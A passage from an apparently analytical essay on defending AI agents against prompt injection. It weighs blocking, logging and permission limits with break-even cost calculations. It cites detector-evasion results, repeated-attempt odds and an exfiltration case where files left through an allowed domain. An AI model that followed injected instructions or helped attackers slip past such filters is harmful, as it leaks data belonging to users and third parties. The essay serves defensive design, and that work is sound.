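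When an operator blocks a message, the model never reads it, so the operator can't observe whether the model would have followed the instruction. The operator then has to estimate s from tests in an isolated copy of the agent.

### Where the rule is weakest

The gain from blocking is proportional to p, and few operators know p to within a factor of ten. In the $50,000 case, blocking is worthwhile if one output in 10,000 contains an injection, but not if one in 100,000 does.

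The 5% figure for s is also high for the best current models. Claude Opus 5 followed 0.2% of single attempts in the tests described earlier. At that rate, blocking is worthwhile only if the possible damage exceeds about $134,000. An earlier Claude model had a rate of 17.8% when it operated a graphical interface, which would lower the threshold to about $1,500. Operators should repeat the calculation when they change models.

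Multiplying s by r_b assumes that the detector catches the same share of successful attacks as of all attacks. It may well catch a smaller share, because crude injections are probably the easiest both to detect and to resist. A detector could catch 80% of all injections but a much smaller share of those the model would have followed. The rule should use recall on successful attacks, which neither Liu nor Lan and colleagues measured.

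Attackers also respond to the policy. If a company checks web pages but not calendar invitations, attackers will move their injections to the invitations, and the p measured last month will no longer apply. An attacker who knew how Kumar and Sahaym's filter worked could get 97.7% of planted documents past it. Even without such knowledge, an attacker can keep trying. If a detector has 95% recall and the model follows 5% of the injections that get through, each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success, and 277 independent attempts give the attacker an even chance of at least one success.

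Averages are a poor guide to rare, very large losses. For a company, five losses of $50,000 a year and a 0.5% yearly chance of losing $50 million both average $250,000 a year. The company can budget for the smaller losses, but the large one might bankrupt it, so it may reasonably pay more than $250,000 a year to avoid that risk. Damage can also fall on people outside the company, such as customers whose records leak, and the rule includes their losses only if the operator adds them to D.

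Lee and colleagues warn that trying to quantify every factor usually gives misleading results, and recommend comparing relative magnitudes instead. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, are more willing to calculate, but want organisations to use their own data because published industry figures are a poor substitute. For agents, break-even values are the most practical compromise, because an operator who can't estimate the damage from a leak to within $10,000 may still be certain that it exceeds $5,350.

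### When permissions matter more than either policy

Blocking and logging both depend on a detector noticing the attack, but limiting what the agent can do also reduces the damage from attacks that the detector misses. In the $50,000 case, blocking with a detector that has 80% recall leaves a fifth of the expected damage. If the operator instead allows the assistant to send mail only within the company, and this cuts the possible damage by 90%, to $5,000, the expected damage is half of what blocking would leave, with no delay or withheld messages. The $5,000 is also below the $5,350 at which blocking starts to be worthwhile, so the operator no longer needs to make users wait.

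*AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026) argues that operators should rely mainly on such limits and use detectors only to reduce the number of attacks that reach them. The post lists four controls: verifying who is behind each call, issuing access tokens that work on only one server, exposing only the necessary tools, and restricting where data can go. Its publisher, Zuplo, sells these controls, but the argument doesn't depend on its product, because an access rule applies the same way no matter how persuasive the injection is or how many times the attacker has tried.

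Limits should come first when the task doesn't need the permission, because removing it doesn't affect the task. The agencies give the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Limits should also come first when the possible damage is so large that even the attacks a detector misses are unacceptable. In Ulvila and Gaffney's analysis, if missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, and more than about one session in 140 is an intrusion, their example system does best by treating every session as an attack. The equivalent for an agent is never to let it read outside text. With the inputs of the $50,000 case, that becomes the cheapest policy once the possible damage reaches about $1 million. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out the office assistant as long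 as it can open confidential contracts.

Limits work less well when an agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. An agent that confirms invoices has to send mail to outsiders, and in PromptArmor's demonstration the files left through a domain that Claude Cowork was allowed to contact. Narrower limits, such as a list of known suppliers or a maximum payment, can still help. Assaraf recommends matching the control to the action, so that approved read-only queries run automatically, reversible changes get tighter checks, and a person approves anything irreversible or far-reaching. In his experience, requiring approval for every action in a live system made agents nearly useless during incidents, when people most needed quick investigation.
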